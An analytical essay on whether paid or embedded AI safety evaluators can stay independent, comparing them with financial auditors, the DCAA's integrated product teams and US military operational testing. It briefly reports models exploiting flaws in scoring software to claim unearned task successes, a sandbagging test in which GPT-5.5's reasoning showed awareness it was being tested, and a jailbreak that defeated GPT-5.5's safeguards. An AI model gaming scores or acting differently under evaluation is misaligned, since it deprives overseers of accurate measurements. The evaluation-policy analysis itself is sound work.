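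Experts are also poor at noticing their own bias. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers sent participants their scores to show them how they compared, but this did little to make them recognise their bias. Randy Otto, a forensic psychologist, described the usual attitude as "it's a problem, but it's not a problem for me". An evaluator may therefore be sincere in saying that money doesn't affect its judgement, but this gives outsiders very little evidence that it's true.

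The experiment does not isolate the effect of money, since the researchers paid everyone. The experts may have leaned towards their supposed side out of loyalty or a wish to be useful. The bias also varies between tasks. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* reports a later experiment in which the side that hired mock experts had no statistically significant effect on how credible they rated a witness's statement. Those working for the defence did, however, pay more attention to reasons for doubting the statement.

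When each side in a court case calls an expert, the judge can compare the two, and their biases may partly cancel out. Nobody routinely hires a second team to argue that an AI company's model is dangerous, so a tendency to favour the client would push most paid evaluations in the same direction. Embedded evaluators also could probably not do their work without knowing which company had given them access.

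### Other business with the client

A firm can reward an evaluator through other contracts as well as the evaluation fee. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions from it in consulting fees. According to the paper, Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

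The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricts the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. This takes away one way a company could reward its auditor, but the company still pays for the audit itself. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

Researchers have disagreed about whether consulting fees lower the quality of audits, which is harder to establish than the Enron story suggests. They can't assign consulting contracts at random, so they have to compare companies that buy a lot of advice from their auditor with companies that buy little. A company in difficulty may need more advice and also have worse accounts, which makes consulting look harmful even if it isn't. An auditor who also advises a company may understand it better and detect more errors, but be reluctant to report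 them. Audit quality depends on both detection and reporting, so the better detection could hide the reluctance to report. Two competent studies can therefore reach opposite answers because they examined different companies or services, or measured quality differently.

Credit ratings allow a cleaner comparison, because two agencies often rate the same company. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia that compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This supports the idea that the amount of money matters, as well as who pays it.

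Dependence on a single client can also threaten an evaluator's independence. An evaluator with 20 equal clients loses 5% of its income if one leaves, while an evaluator with three equal clients loses a third. Accounting firms can spread their work across thousands of companies, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a specialist evaluator that lives on fees will almost inevitably depend heavily on each of them. A large consulting company avoids this problem but is more likely to have other business with the developers.

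### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Accenture, a consulting company that helps businesses and governments adopt AI, has that kind of business with Anthropic. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture would work inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation.

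Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. It defended this by citing the importance and urgency of the work, and said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It had already taken that position in a policy framework published in June, as The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that it is awkward to announce an arrangement and concede in the same text that it should work differently. The concession still gives outsiders a standard for judging what Anthropic does next.

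The two companies had announced a much larger commercial partnership nine months earlier, in December 2025. They set up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice that helps Accenture's clients use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude, and tens of thousands of its developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic (2025) called this its largest deployment. The companies also planned to sell a joint product and to invest together in a centre for designing new products.

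These ties would give Accenture reasons to be lenient even if someone else paid for the evaluation. If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, the firm's consultants would find it harder to sell Claude to banks and hospitals. Anthropic could also respond to a bad report by becoming less committed to the partnership, while leaving the evaluation contract unchanged. The deal appears to fail a condition in the evaluators' open letter, published the same day, that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with AI companies.

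Faculty's role puts some distance between the evaluators and the consultants who sell Claude. Accountants recognise separate teams with separate reporting lines as a safeguard, but mainly against threats that arise from what individuals have done or whom they know. The separation helps less if Accenture as a whole loses money when Claude looks dangerous, because the loss is the same whichever team writes the report.

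Accenture also has some reasons not to be lenient. It has many other clients, so it could displease Anthropic at less risk than a small nonprofit that lives on fees. Its reputation is valuable and would suffer if a disaster exposed a lenient report. It also does not rely on Claude alone. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic.

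But a reputation offers only limited protection, and Andersen had one too. Duflo and colleagues accept that a market with a few well-known auditors gives each of them stronger reasons to be accurate, but they add that recent American history shows this is not enough without regulatory oversight. Accenture also has a new interest in keeping developers happy, because its planned $1 billion investment will pay off only if they keep inviting its evaluators in. It intends to do similar work for other AI companies, and if it became known for severity at Anthropic, it might lose those contracts as well.

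### Evaluators that decline or limit payment

METR has gone further than Accenture in avoiding company money. It says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it discussed working inside Anthropic on the understanding that it would cover its own costs. Anthropic therefore cannot use the most direct threat, cancelling a fee, but it can still withdraw other things METR values, such as free use of its models.

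Critics have nonetheless questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The Straits Times names David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, as one of these critics. METR's assurance covers companies and executives, while the critics are concerned about investors and staff, so both claims can be true. The size of any donations from people who own Anthropic shares would reveal more than a list of shared acquaintances. If such donors supplied 2% of METR's budget, it could risk displeasing them, but if they supplied half, a report that reduced the value of Anthropic's shares could also reduce METR's income.

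Donors who fear AI create the opposite pressure, towards harsher assessments. An evaluator with both kinds of donor has some reason to exaggerate danger and some to play it down, but the two pressures may not be equal. Critics would do better to ask which donors METR could not operate without.

SecureBio asks for money to cover the costs of assessment in some engagements with companies and accepts none in others. It states in every public report whether it received funding. It never agrees to funding that depends on the results, and it does not let AI developers have organisational or financial control over its work.

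A ban on payment by results is necessary but fairly weak. A developer can pay the full fee for an unflattering assessment and hire another evaluator next time. US credit rating agencies made a similar change in 2008, when they agreed with New York's attorney general to require payment up front. An agency paid in advance no longer has to please the client to collect this year's fee, but it may still want next year's. SecureBio's practice of covering only its costs helps more, because losing a contract matters less when it brings in no profit, though it can still matter to an organisation with salaries to pay.

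### Who picks the evaluator and who can withdraw the money

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion, this is roughly $10 million to $50 million, which they compare to the average audit fee of a large listed American company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would set minimum requirements for evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide the initial funding.

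The suggested rate may be too low for embedded work, as it was proposed before any developer had offered to let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's expected investment in its arrangement with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, four times the top of the suggested range. The comparison is rough because that money is meant to build up a new field as well as pay for evaluations.

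A pooled fund weakens each company's hold over its evaluator. If five companies contribute equally and one leaves after a bad report, the fund loses 20% of its income, whereas an evaluator paid by that company alone would lose all of its income. But the contributors share an interest in lenient evaluations and could press the fund for them together. A compulsory levy would prevent companies from leaving or threatening to leave. Companies could also commit to several years of contributions before they know who will evaluate them.

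| Source of money | Who picks the evaluator | Who can withdraw the money |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payment, as at Accenture | The developer | The developer |
| Philanthropy, as at METR | The evaluator offers and the developer agrees | Donors |
| Pooled industry fund, as Koivula and Tlaie propose | The fund | Developers, unless they have to contribute |
| Public money | A government body | Whoever controls that body's budget |

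Changing who pays the evaluator does not by itself stop the developer from choosing whom to admit. Even an evaluator that takes no company money, such as METR, can work inside a developer only if the developer agrees. A pooled fund could choose the strictest evaluator in the field, and the developer could still refuse it access. In Gujarat, the regulator told plants in writing that the new rules applied, and a plant that submitted no audit risked closure. A voluntary fund for AI evaluation would copy Gujarat's central payment but not the legal duty to accept the auditor, and the experiment offers no evidence on how well that would work.

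Governments can create such a duty, and they can pay evaluators without asking AI companies for money, but they also have interests in the results. A government that wants its domestic AI industry to win may not welcome an alarming report, while one that has quarrelled with a particular company may accept one too readily. Ministers can also cut an evaluator's budget for reasons unrelated to its work. The Straits Times reports that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, supported embedded evaluators but cautioned that a handful of entities should not control oversight. His company builds and sells AI, so he has an interest in who controls oversight, but the worry applies to a single government funder as much as to a single industry fund.

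Anthropic plans to work with different evaluators under different funding arrangements until pooled or public funding exists, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. This could provide some of the missing evidence. Anthropic could give the same question and records to an evaluator it pays and one it doesn't, and let both publish before either sees the other's answer. The comparison would be less clean than the forensic experiment, since Anthropic would have chosen both evaluators and they would differ in skill as well as funding. If the paid evaluator were still consistently milder across many questions, outsiders would have good reason to discount its reports.

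## Auditors who advise on the work they later audit

Auditors can lose independence even when the firm neither chooses nor pays them, because they may have helped produce the work they audit. Suppose a contractor shows an auditor a draft estimate for wiring an aircraft, and she suggests basing the labor hours on those for an earlier model. Six months later she audits the finished estimate and finds it far too high. To report this, she has to admit that her own advice was bad, and the contractor can reply that it only did what she suggested.

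The parts of the draft that the auditor didn't comment on can cause trouble too. If she read 100 pages and marked ten, the contractor will assume she was happy with the other 90. If she later reports a fault in those pages, she also reveals that she missed it the first time. She may also read the final version less carefully because she already knows what it is supposed to say.

### The SEC's four tests

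Every auditor gives some advice, if only by pointing out mistakes, so regulators need a way to tell when it has gone too far. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees companies that sell shares to the public, starts with four tests, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021). It asks whether a service or relationship

- gives the accountant and the client a shared or conflicting interest;
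- leaves the accountant auditing its own work;
- has the accountant acting as the client's manager or employee;
- makes the accountant an advocate for the client.

An accounting firm that keeps a listed company's books can't also audit them, because it would be checking its own entries. An auditor can prepare the company's tax return if the audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit) approves it in advance. But the tax bill also appears in the accounts, so the auditor may still be checking some of its own work.

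The tests overlap. An auditor who decides how a client should value its unsold stock is acting as a manager, and will later have to audit that decision. The tests also leave a lot to judgement. The regulation says that it can't cover every circumstance, and the SEC (2022) restated that how the tests apply may depend on the facts. Recommending a particular way of counting stock falls somewhere between telling a company that its count is wrong, which is ordinary auditing, and doing the count for it, which isn't. Most advice on a draft also falls somewhere in between.

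### How integrated product teams worked

The US military gave its auditors a lot of this in-between work in the 1990s. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) audits companies that sell to the Department of Defense. It checks the prices they propose and the systems they use to estimate costs and send bills. Traditionally, a contractor finished its proposal before DCAA examined it.

In 1995, the Secretary of Defense told the department to use integrated product teams wherever they made sense. These teams brought together people from all the relevant specialisms to settle problems as they arose. On a pricing team, auditors reviewed parts of a contractor's proposal while the contractor was still writing the rest. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Defense Contract Audit Agency's Role in Integrated Product Teams* (2001), DCAA's team assignments rose from 63 in fiscal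 year 1995 to 498 in 1999, and the value of the proposals involved rose from $0.3 billion to $19.2 billion.

DCAA had rules to prevent self-review. Its 1996 guidance told auditors to participate fully in the teams but not to prepare the contractor's proposal. Its manual told them to audit each part only after the contractor's management had approved it, and barred them from making agreements about the scope of an audit.

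The Inspector General reviewed 39 team audits at two Lockheed Martin businesses and Northrop Grumman, and concluded that the auditors had built good working relationships while keeping their independence. The evidence for this was rather weak. Nine of the 39 files did not adequately record what the auditor had done on the team, so an inspector couldn't tell from them whether the auditor had coached the contractor through a draft. Twelve of the final reports did not mention the team at all.

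Auditors at one of the Lockheed Martin sites thought it inappropriate to give an audit opinion after working on a team, so they reported only the results of specific checks. The Inspector General criticised them for this, partly because they had left out tests of whether the contractor complied with accounting standards.

### An audit with an agreed result

A year after the Inspector General's favourable report, an audit in California went badly wrong. A series of investigations uncovered it, beginning, according to *Senate Hearing 110-1035*, after a DCAA auditor phoned a hotline in autumn 2005 to complain that supervisors were breaking the rules to favour certain contractors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, examined 13 such cases in *DCAA Audits* (2008).

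The California case concerned a subsidiary of "Contractor A", one of the five largest defence contractors. DCAA had reported in 2000 and 2001 that the subsidiary's estimates of labour hours were inadequate. In response, the department set up an integrated product team of contracting officials, Air Force buyers, the contractor's managers and DCAA auditors. The team was a key part of the contractor's plan to correct its estimates, and DCAA then had to determine in an audit whether the plan had worked.

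In March 2002, DCAA's resident auditor, who ran its office at the site, settled the terms of that audit with the contractor in a "letter of understanding". The contractor knew in advance which proposals the auditors would examine. The auditors would review its estimates at three stages, advise on corrections each time, and report only after the contractor had reworked the estimates and the two sides had agreed on them. The auditors told GAO that DCAA normally let a contractor produce several final proposals and then picked some at random to examine.

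GAO judged that the letter had in effect predetermined a favourable opinion. The audit was supposed to establish whether the contractor's system produced sound estimates, and estimates that the auditors had helped to correct could not show that. Suppose, for illustration, that the first draft of each estimate contains ten faults, and that the auditors review it twice, each time catching 70% of the remaining faults, which the contractor then corrects. The first review leaves three faults and the second leaves about one. An audit of the final version will find a nearly perfect estimate, but once the auditors stop helping, the contractor's estimates will contain ten faults again.

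The contractor could not produce acceptable estimates even after the auditors had reviewed them twice. In October 2002, the auditors drafted an opinion of "inadequate in part", the middle of DCAA's three grades, and identified $11 million in unsupported labour charges. The contractor's head of estimating had already threatened to take such an opinion to the highest level he could reach in the government and his own company.

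DCAA moved the audit's supervisor to another job in November, although he had asked to finish the audit first. In January 2003, the resident auditor demanded in several emails that the senior auditor change his working papers to support an "adequate" opinion. An Air Force official who knew she had threatened the senior auditor with personnel action advised him not to lose his job over the disagreement. He gave in, and a new supervisor issued the "adequate" report in February.

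In additions to the papers, the senior auditor wrote that the contractor had corrected the original fault "due to the government's participation" in the team. DCAA was citing its own help as evidence that the contractor's system worked.

The auditors who had advised on the drafts were still willing to fault the final versions. The pressure to pass them came from the resident auditor, who, according to the senior auditor, didn't want the report to contradict DCAA's recent opinions on the contractor's proposals. An office can therefore have a stake in its earlier work even when its auditors are willing to be critical.

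DCAA denied that there was an up-front agreement and said that the original auditors had not collected enough evidence for their draft opinion. GAO replied that the working papers clearly documented the agreement. In January 2007, the Inspector General had also concluded that the papers supported the draft opinion, not the published one.

### How much joint work was to blame

The other cases suggest that DCAA's problems were worse but that teams were a less important part of them. GAO found that the working papers did not adequately support the published opinion in any of the 14 audits it examined at two offices. It also questioned 62 reports by a third office on price proposals connected with over $6.4 billion in contract negotiations.

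A failure rate of 14 out of 14 is weak evidence about DCAA's work as a whole, because GAO was following up complaints. DCAA objected that the cases were a very small part of what the three offices did. GAO also did not repeat the audits, so it could show that an opinion lacked support but not always that it was wrong. Supervisors were probably right to remove some of the findings. DCAA later concluded that one auditor's finding of up to $3.5 million in overbilling was based on a flawed procedure, and GAO agreed that a supervisor in another case had been right to drop two findings. However, when DCAA did new audits in three of the cases, it found many significant deficiencies.

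The wider review, GAO's *DCAA Audits* (2009), covered 69 assignments at seven offices in all five DCAA regions. Of these, 37 were audits of contractors' control systems and 32 dealt with costs and payments. GAO found similar problems nationwide, including compromised independence and too little testing, and DCAA withdrew 80 reports. GAO had chosen offices that mostly gave favourable opinions, so the sample was not random.

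GAO found improper influence by contractors or government buyers in three of the 13 cases from 2008. Of those three, only the estimating audit centered on an integrated product team. The second case concerned Contractor A's price for supporting satellite launches. DCAA had given an earlier version of the proposal an adverse opinion, and Air Force lawyers had told the buyers that they couldn't negotiate the contract if DCAA gave another. In December 2005, the buyers and the contractor met a DCAA regional manager to discuss how to proceed.

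The regional manager watched the contractor demonstrate its accounting and decided that it had broken no accounting standards. The auditors told GAO that she instructed them to leave these issues out of their papers and later had their draft opinion raised from "inadequate" to "inadequate in part". The higher rating allowed negotiations to go ahead, and the department approved a contract worth $967.8 million. DCAA denied that pressure had affected the opinion.

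In the third case, a supervisor said that government contracting officers sometimes told auditors to report on a proposal in as few as 20 days, using whatever information they had, and not to mention what was missing. Leaving the teams would have done little to prevent either of these cases. The buyers needed DCAA's opinions to sign contracts, and could pressure its auditors whether or not they were on the same team.

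Production targets and weak supervision explain more of the failures. DCAA measured productivity by dividing the contract dollars audited by the hours spent, which rewarded auditors for finishing large audits quickly. Its staff fell from almost 6,000 auditors in 1989 to about 3,500 in 2007, when they completed around 40,000 audits a year, or about 11 each. One office issued 92% of its 2005 reports on contractors' control systems in the last two weeks of the fiscal year. At the end of that December, a supervisor there asked an auditor to write a favourable report in a day, using standard wording. The supervisor told GAO that he had too much work to read the papers supporting it.

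Favourable opinions also took less work under DCAA's procedures. A supervisor could sign an "adequate" report if the manager had delegated that authority, but any other opinion needed the manager's signature and a follow-up audit within six months. At the office that produced the 62 price reports, trainees had worked on 18 of the audits, and two supervisors admitted that they generally didn't review the final papers until after the reports had gone out.

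Auditors could also defer to contractors without joining a team. GAO's 2009 review describes an auditor who skipped detailed tests of a combat-systems company's billing because "the contractor would not appreciate it". In another audit, an Iraq reconstruction contractor objected to a draft listing eight significant deficiencies. The auditors dropped five and downgraded the other three to suggestions without doing any new work.

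Joint work was therefore probably a minor cause of DCAA's problems overall, although it was central to the estimating audit. GAO did not compare team audits with conventional ones, so its reviews can't show how often the teams led to auditors reviewing their own work. The Inspector General's 39 files are more reassuring, but only if the auditors recorded their most awkward conversations in them.

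### Leaving the teams

DCAA withdrew from all integrated product teams on 5 August 2008, two weeks after GAO published its findings. In a memorandum six days later, DCAA (2008) explained that it had withdrawn out of concern that taking part broke government auditing standards. Auditors could still audit a proposal, or a finished part of one, while a team was working on it, but only if the contracting officer requested the audit, the contractor's management had approved the text, and DCAA issued a report with an independent opinion. Auditors could no longer comment on a contractor's draft proposals, policies or accounting disclosures.

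Contractors could still learn about a fault early under these rules. If a contractor submitted its list of materials first, DCAA could audit that list before the rest of the proposal was ready. But DCAA would put its criticism in a formal report, so nobody could later deny that the fault had existed.

DCAA's *Audit Guidance on In-Process Integrated Product Teams (IPTs) Assignments* (2008) required auditors who withdrew before the work was finished to warn in their reports that DCAA's participation may have impaired their independence, or appeared to. The same warning applied to any part of the proposal that the team submitted later. This was sensible because a contractor could easily have used the auditors' earlier advice in those later parts.

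The guidance also covered contractors that repair a faulty system during an audit. If auditors test the repair and find that it works, they should call the system adequate but still list the fault in their report. An embedded AI evaluator could follow the same rule when a developer fixes a weakness the evaluator pointed out. Listing the fixed weakness would count as reporting in DeAngelo's definition of audit quality.

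DCAA gave up other advisory work as well. In September 2008, it decided that its staff would not join any new boards for evaluating competing bids. Another memorandum from DCAA (2008), issued in November, cited standards that forbid the agency from auditing its own work. DCAA kept a group of financial advisers but put them all under a separate headquarters division.

It is hard to tell how much the withdrawal helped. The audits in GAO's 2009 review dated from fiscal years 2004 to 2006, before any of these changes. GAO credited DCAA with several positive steps since then, but still found fundamental weaknesses in its mission, performance measures and staff management, which had little to do with teams.

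### What early advice was worth

The teams existed for a good reason: faults are usually easier to fix before other work depends on them. If a contractor uses the wrong overhead rate, an auditor who sees the first spreadsheet can have it corrected in an afternoon. If nobody notices until the contractor has priced 40 sections of the proposal with that rate, it has to redo them all while the government waits. Proposals should also be better prepared if the contractor knows from the start which records the auditors will want.

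The people involved mostly liked the arrangement. The Department of Defense Inspector General spoke to eight auditors who had completed 28 of the 39 team audits, and all but one thought the process helped. They gained a better understanding of what the military needed and easier access to technical information. Four weapons-buying offices said they awarded contracts considerably faster, but only two could give specific examples. The Inspector General had planned to measure how much the auditors contributed to the time saved, but dropped the idea because the data did not seem to exist.

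The extra time auditors spend on team audits is better documented. In fiscal year 2000, a team audit took 242 hours on average, compared with 73 for a conventional review of a price proposal. Some of the gap may be due to proposal size, since in 1999 the proposals handled by teams averaged about $39 million and the others about $13 million. DCAA attributed much of the gap to meetings, many of which seemed unrelated to auditing.

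When the auditors left, contractors lost the auditors' informal comments on drafts, and the auditors could no longer hear engineers explain the assumptions behind an estimate as they made them. These conversations were probably both the most useful part of the arrangement and the part that most compromised the auditors' independence. The loss can't be measured without the missing data on time saved. It may have been small for an experienced contractor that knew what DCAA expected, and larger for a company bidding for the first time.

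Someone else, such as a government pricing specialist, could have given the contractor the same advice on the draft and left DCAA to audit the final version. The government would have paid for two people to learn about the same proposal, but the auditor would not have had to assess their own advice. Whether the adviser and the auditor can belong to the same organisation is a harder question.

### When a firewall is enough

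US procurement rules address a similar problem when the government hires private companies to advise it. A company has an organisational conflict of interest if its other work could distort its advice or give it an unfair advantage. Procurement specialists distinguish three kinds of conflict.

- Impaired objectivity: the company has to judge something that affects its own business. A consultancy assesses a payroll system that its subsidiary supplied.
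- Biased ground rules: the company helps to write the requirements for a contract that it may later bid for. A radio manufacturer drafts the specification for the army's new radios.
- Unequal access to information: the company's government work gives it information that rival bidders don't have. A firm that manages an agency's purchasing records has seen what its competitors charge.

The official in charge of the contract is supposed to look for such conflicts early and avoid, neutralise or reduce them. The government can bar the company from bidding on a later contract, or give the sensitive part of the job to someone else. A cheaper option is a firewall, which gives two teams in the same company separate staff and files and forbids them to discuss the work with each other.

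Suppose a company has one division that helps a government agency assess software suppliers and another that sells software. The assessors have seen a competitor's confidential prices. If they shared these with the sales division, it could bid just below the competitor. A firewall between the two divisions can prevent this unfair advantage by keeping the prices from the sales staff.

If the agency asks the assessors to judge software from their own company's sales division, a firewall such as Accenture's separate evaluation team helps little, because a bad review costs the employer money whichever team writes it. The agency needs an assessor from another company. A firewall doesn't do much about biased ground rules either, since the people who write a specification can usually check their employer's website to see what it sells.

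DCAA earned no profit from passing Contractor A, so it had no business interest of this kind. But the resident auditor wanted to avoid contradicting earlier opinions, which shows that an organisation can have a reputation to protect as well as sales. If one DCAA team had advised on the estimates and another had audited them, the second team would still have answered to the same resident auditor.

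AI evaluators could run into both problems. An organisation with a team inside each of two developers could use a firewall to keep each developer's secrets from the other. If one of those teams had helped its developer design a system for monitoring AI agents, the organisation could send different staff to assess the system. That may be enough if the first team had only made a few suggestions. If it had largely designed the system, the second team would have to tell its own employer if the design had failed, so the developer would do better to ask a different organisation.

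## Designing tests together with the developer

Evaluators who design a test with a developer risk the same kind of self-review as the defence auditors who helped to correct a contractor's estimates. The developer could also influence the result before anyone runs the test. A driving school that could choose the test route would not need to pressure the examiner, because it could pick a route without roundabouts.

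Few evaluators can design a good test of a new AI model alone. The developer knows which tools help the model perform best and which test questions the model may have seen in training. This knowledge can improve the tasks, methods and pass mark of a co-designed test, but the developer's interests can also distort them.

### Choosing the question and the tasks

A test can be accurate but too narrow in what it measures. Before releasing the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, because outsiders would be able to retrain it after the release. OpenAI calls this method malicious fine-tuning, and it asked outside reviewers to criticise it. One of the reviewers, METR (2025), made 17 recommendations and later published an account of what OpenAI had done with them.

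OpenAI decided which recommendations were in scope. They had to concern extra tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, bear on catastrophic risk, and take no more than 14 business days with data that OpenAI could obtain. A company with a release date needs a time limit, but this one excluded any serious problem that would take two months to investigate. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the weights at all. OpenAI also didn't ask it to consider people with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes its own version. Someone who heard only that outsiders had reviewed the safety tests could easily think they had approved the release.

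Developers can suggest good questions too, since their staff have often seen a model do something strange before any outsider has. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to follow. Such a list shows evaluators where the company thinks the risks are, but if they test only what is on it, they will tend to miss risks the company has overlooked or would rather not have tested.

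The developer can identify tasks whose answers appeared in the training data and supply unpublished ones from its own work. But it can also choose tasks that the model has already learned to refuse, so a bad result on the developer's own tasks is more convincing than a good one. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with malicious hacking requests that the company had provided. The institute found a single jailbreak that worked on all of them. If the safeguards had held, outsiders would have had more reason to ask how OpenAI had picked the requests.

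### How hard to push the model

A test of dangerous abilities should show what a model could do for a skilled user, so evaluators have to get the best performance out of it. That performance depends heavily on the "harness", the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. On long hacking tasks, for instance, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed the earlier work and kept the relevant parts. An outside evaluator who didn't know this could have underestimated the danger.

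Test results also depend on how many tokens (the fragments of text that models process) the model is allowed to use. In one of the AI Security Institute's hacking tests, raising this budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so that result was a lower limit on what the model could do.

OpenAI shares guidance with evaluators on how to get the strongest performance from its models, and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding tool. The request is sensible because a poor harness can make a dangerous model look harmless. But evaluators can't easily tell whether they have received the developer's best advice. A developer has good reason to share its tricks when evaluators are comparing its model with a rival's, and less reason when a high score could delay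 a release. Evaluators can partly protect themselves by trying several of their own harnesses and budgets and reporting whether scores were still rising when they stopped.

In the gpt-oss review, the evaluator, METR, gave the developer, OpenAI, advice that made the test tougher. METR asked OpenAI to train the model on material closer to an important biology test, and OpenAI added laboratory protocols into which its o3 model had inserted errors. METR also wanted to know how often the model refused before and after fine-tuning, so that readers wouldn't mistake refusals for inability.

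By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of the seven recommendations on drawing out the model's abilities, including all four that METR had called urgent. It implemented only two of the six recommendations for additional tests. METR was judging how well OpenAI had followed METR's own advice, which is a mild form of self-review, but its published ratings don't look generous.

### Setting the pass mark

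The pass mark in a test of dangerous abilities is the level at which the developer has to treat the model as dangerous. OpenAI's policy on severe risks sets a level called "High". OpenAI's o3 model came close to that level in biology, scoring above the expert baselines in three of four evaluations. It did not do so in ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can detect errors in laboratory protocols. METR therefore thought a model's ProtocolQA score could be especially important in deciding whether OpenAI rated the model High.

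METR asked for additional checks on ProtocolQA. An earlier version had overestimated performance, so OpenAI switched to a corrected version and reran all the models. The correction made the models look safer. Outsiders can trust such a correction more easily when an independent reviewer asked for the check.

METR also asked OpenAI for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI answered that it used "a holistic process" covering test results, possible threats, safeguards and more. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Pre-registration, which means fixing a method or pass mark before seeing the results, reassures outsiders only if someone other than the developer can check what the developer wrote down and when.

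The missing threshold weakens OpenAI's main result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the experiments, reported that the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. The comparison is a measurement, but o3's rating is OpenAI's own judgement. If that judgement was too lenient, gpt-oss could be less capable than o3 and still reach High.

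Developers can help set a test's pass mark because they know how earlier models scored and how much scores vary between runs. They can warn against a mark that a harmless old model would fail. But they may also know roughly how the next model will score, and could set the mark so that that model narrowly passes.

### Scoring the answers and interpreting the result

Even with a fixed pass mark, people can disagree about which answers count. Models sometimes exploit a fault in the scoring software and get credit for work they haven't done. METR initially estimated that GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. OpenAI notes that the estimate fell to about six hours after METR's reviewers removed successes that came from cheating.

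The developer can help by sharing reasoning traces and explaining how the model's tools work. But in a test of dangerous abilities, each success that reviewers disqualify makes the model look safer, so a developer would naturally look harder for cheating among the successes than for broken tasks among the failures. Evaluators should look for both and publish the scores from before and after the corrections so that readers can compare them, as they can with METR's two figures.

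Evaluators and developers can also agree on the scores but disagree about what they mean. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if it understood that a high score might lead its developer to remove knowledge from it or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness that it was in an alignment test, compared with none in versions without that setup. It may have answered correctly because it suspected a test. OpenAI reported both findings in its playbook, but a company that wanted to share only the reassuring one could have reported just the scores.

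A verdict may also concern a different version from the one customers use. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the AI Security Institute found a jailbreak after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its outside testers had confirmed the launch version blocked all verified severe hacking jailbreaks. The institute couldn't properly test that version. Outsiders could therefore rely on the institute's finding only for the earlier safeguards, which had failed, and had to take OpenAI's word that the later ones worked.

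### How the US military divides the work

Weapons buyers have a similar problem, since few people understand a new missile as well as the company that built it. The US military divides testing into developmental and operational stages. Engineers use developmental testing to find faults while they can still fix them, and the manufacturer naturally takes part. Operational testing is done in the field, under realistic combat conditions, to find out whether typical soldiers can use the weapon effectively.

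Title 10 of the U.S. Code makes a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for overseeing operational testing. The Director and the office's staff are independent of the officials responsible for buying weapons. The Director may advise on developmental testing but can't take responsibility for it, which reduces the risk that the office will review its own work.

Developers and independent testers can still use the same data. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can see any Department of Defense records he or she considers necessary, which would include developmental test results, and can send observers to watch the preparations for an operational test. The Director must also tell the program's manager promptly about safety concerns, so developers can learn from the tests without deciding what the results mean.

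Under another section of the U.S. Code, the operational test of a major weapon can't begin until the Director has approved the plan and its funding in writing. The Director also decides how many copies of the weapon to buy for testing. A contractor that helped develop, produce or test the weapon can't take part in setting the criteria for collecting data, assessing performance or evaluating the results, unless its only role was testing the weapon for the government.

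The manufacturer's employees may not help conduct the test either, unless the military plans to have them operate, maintain or support the weapon in combat. If the company's mechanics will repair an aircraft during a war, a test without them would be less realistic. AI evaluators could use a similar rule. A developer's engineers could run the harness if they would also run it for customers, but they could not help set the pass mark.

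Afterwards, the Director reports whether the test was adequate and whether it confirmed that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The defence committees in Congress receive the same report as the Secretary of Defense, who can add comments but can't rewrite it. The department can't make a final decision to go beyond low-rate production until the committees have the report.

The weapon's budget funds the test, but the Director's control of the plan takes away much of the weapon's managers' power to choose the evaluator and shrink the test. If they had full power over both, the funding arrangement would look worrying. Duflo and colleagues' experiment in Gujarat used a similar combination, in which plants faced auditors they had not chosen.

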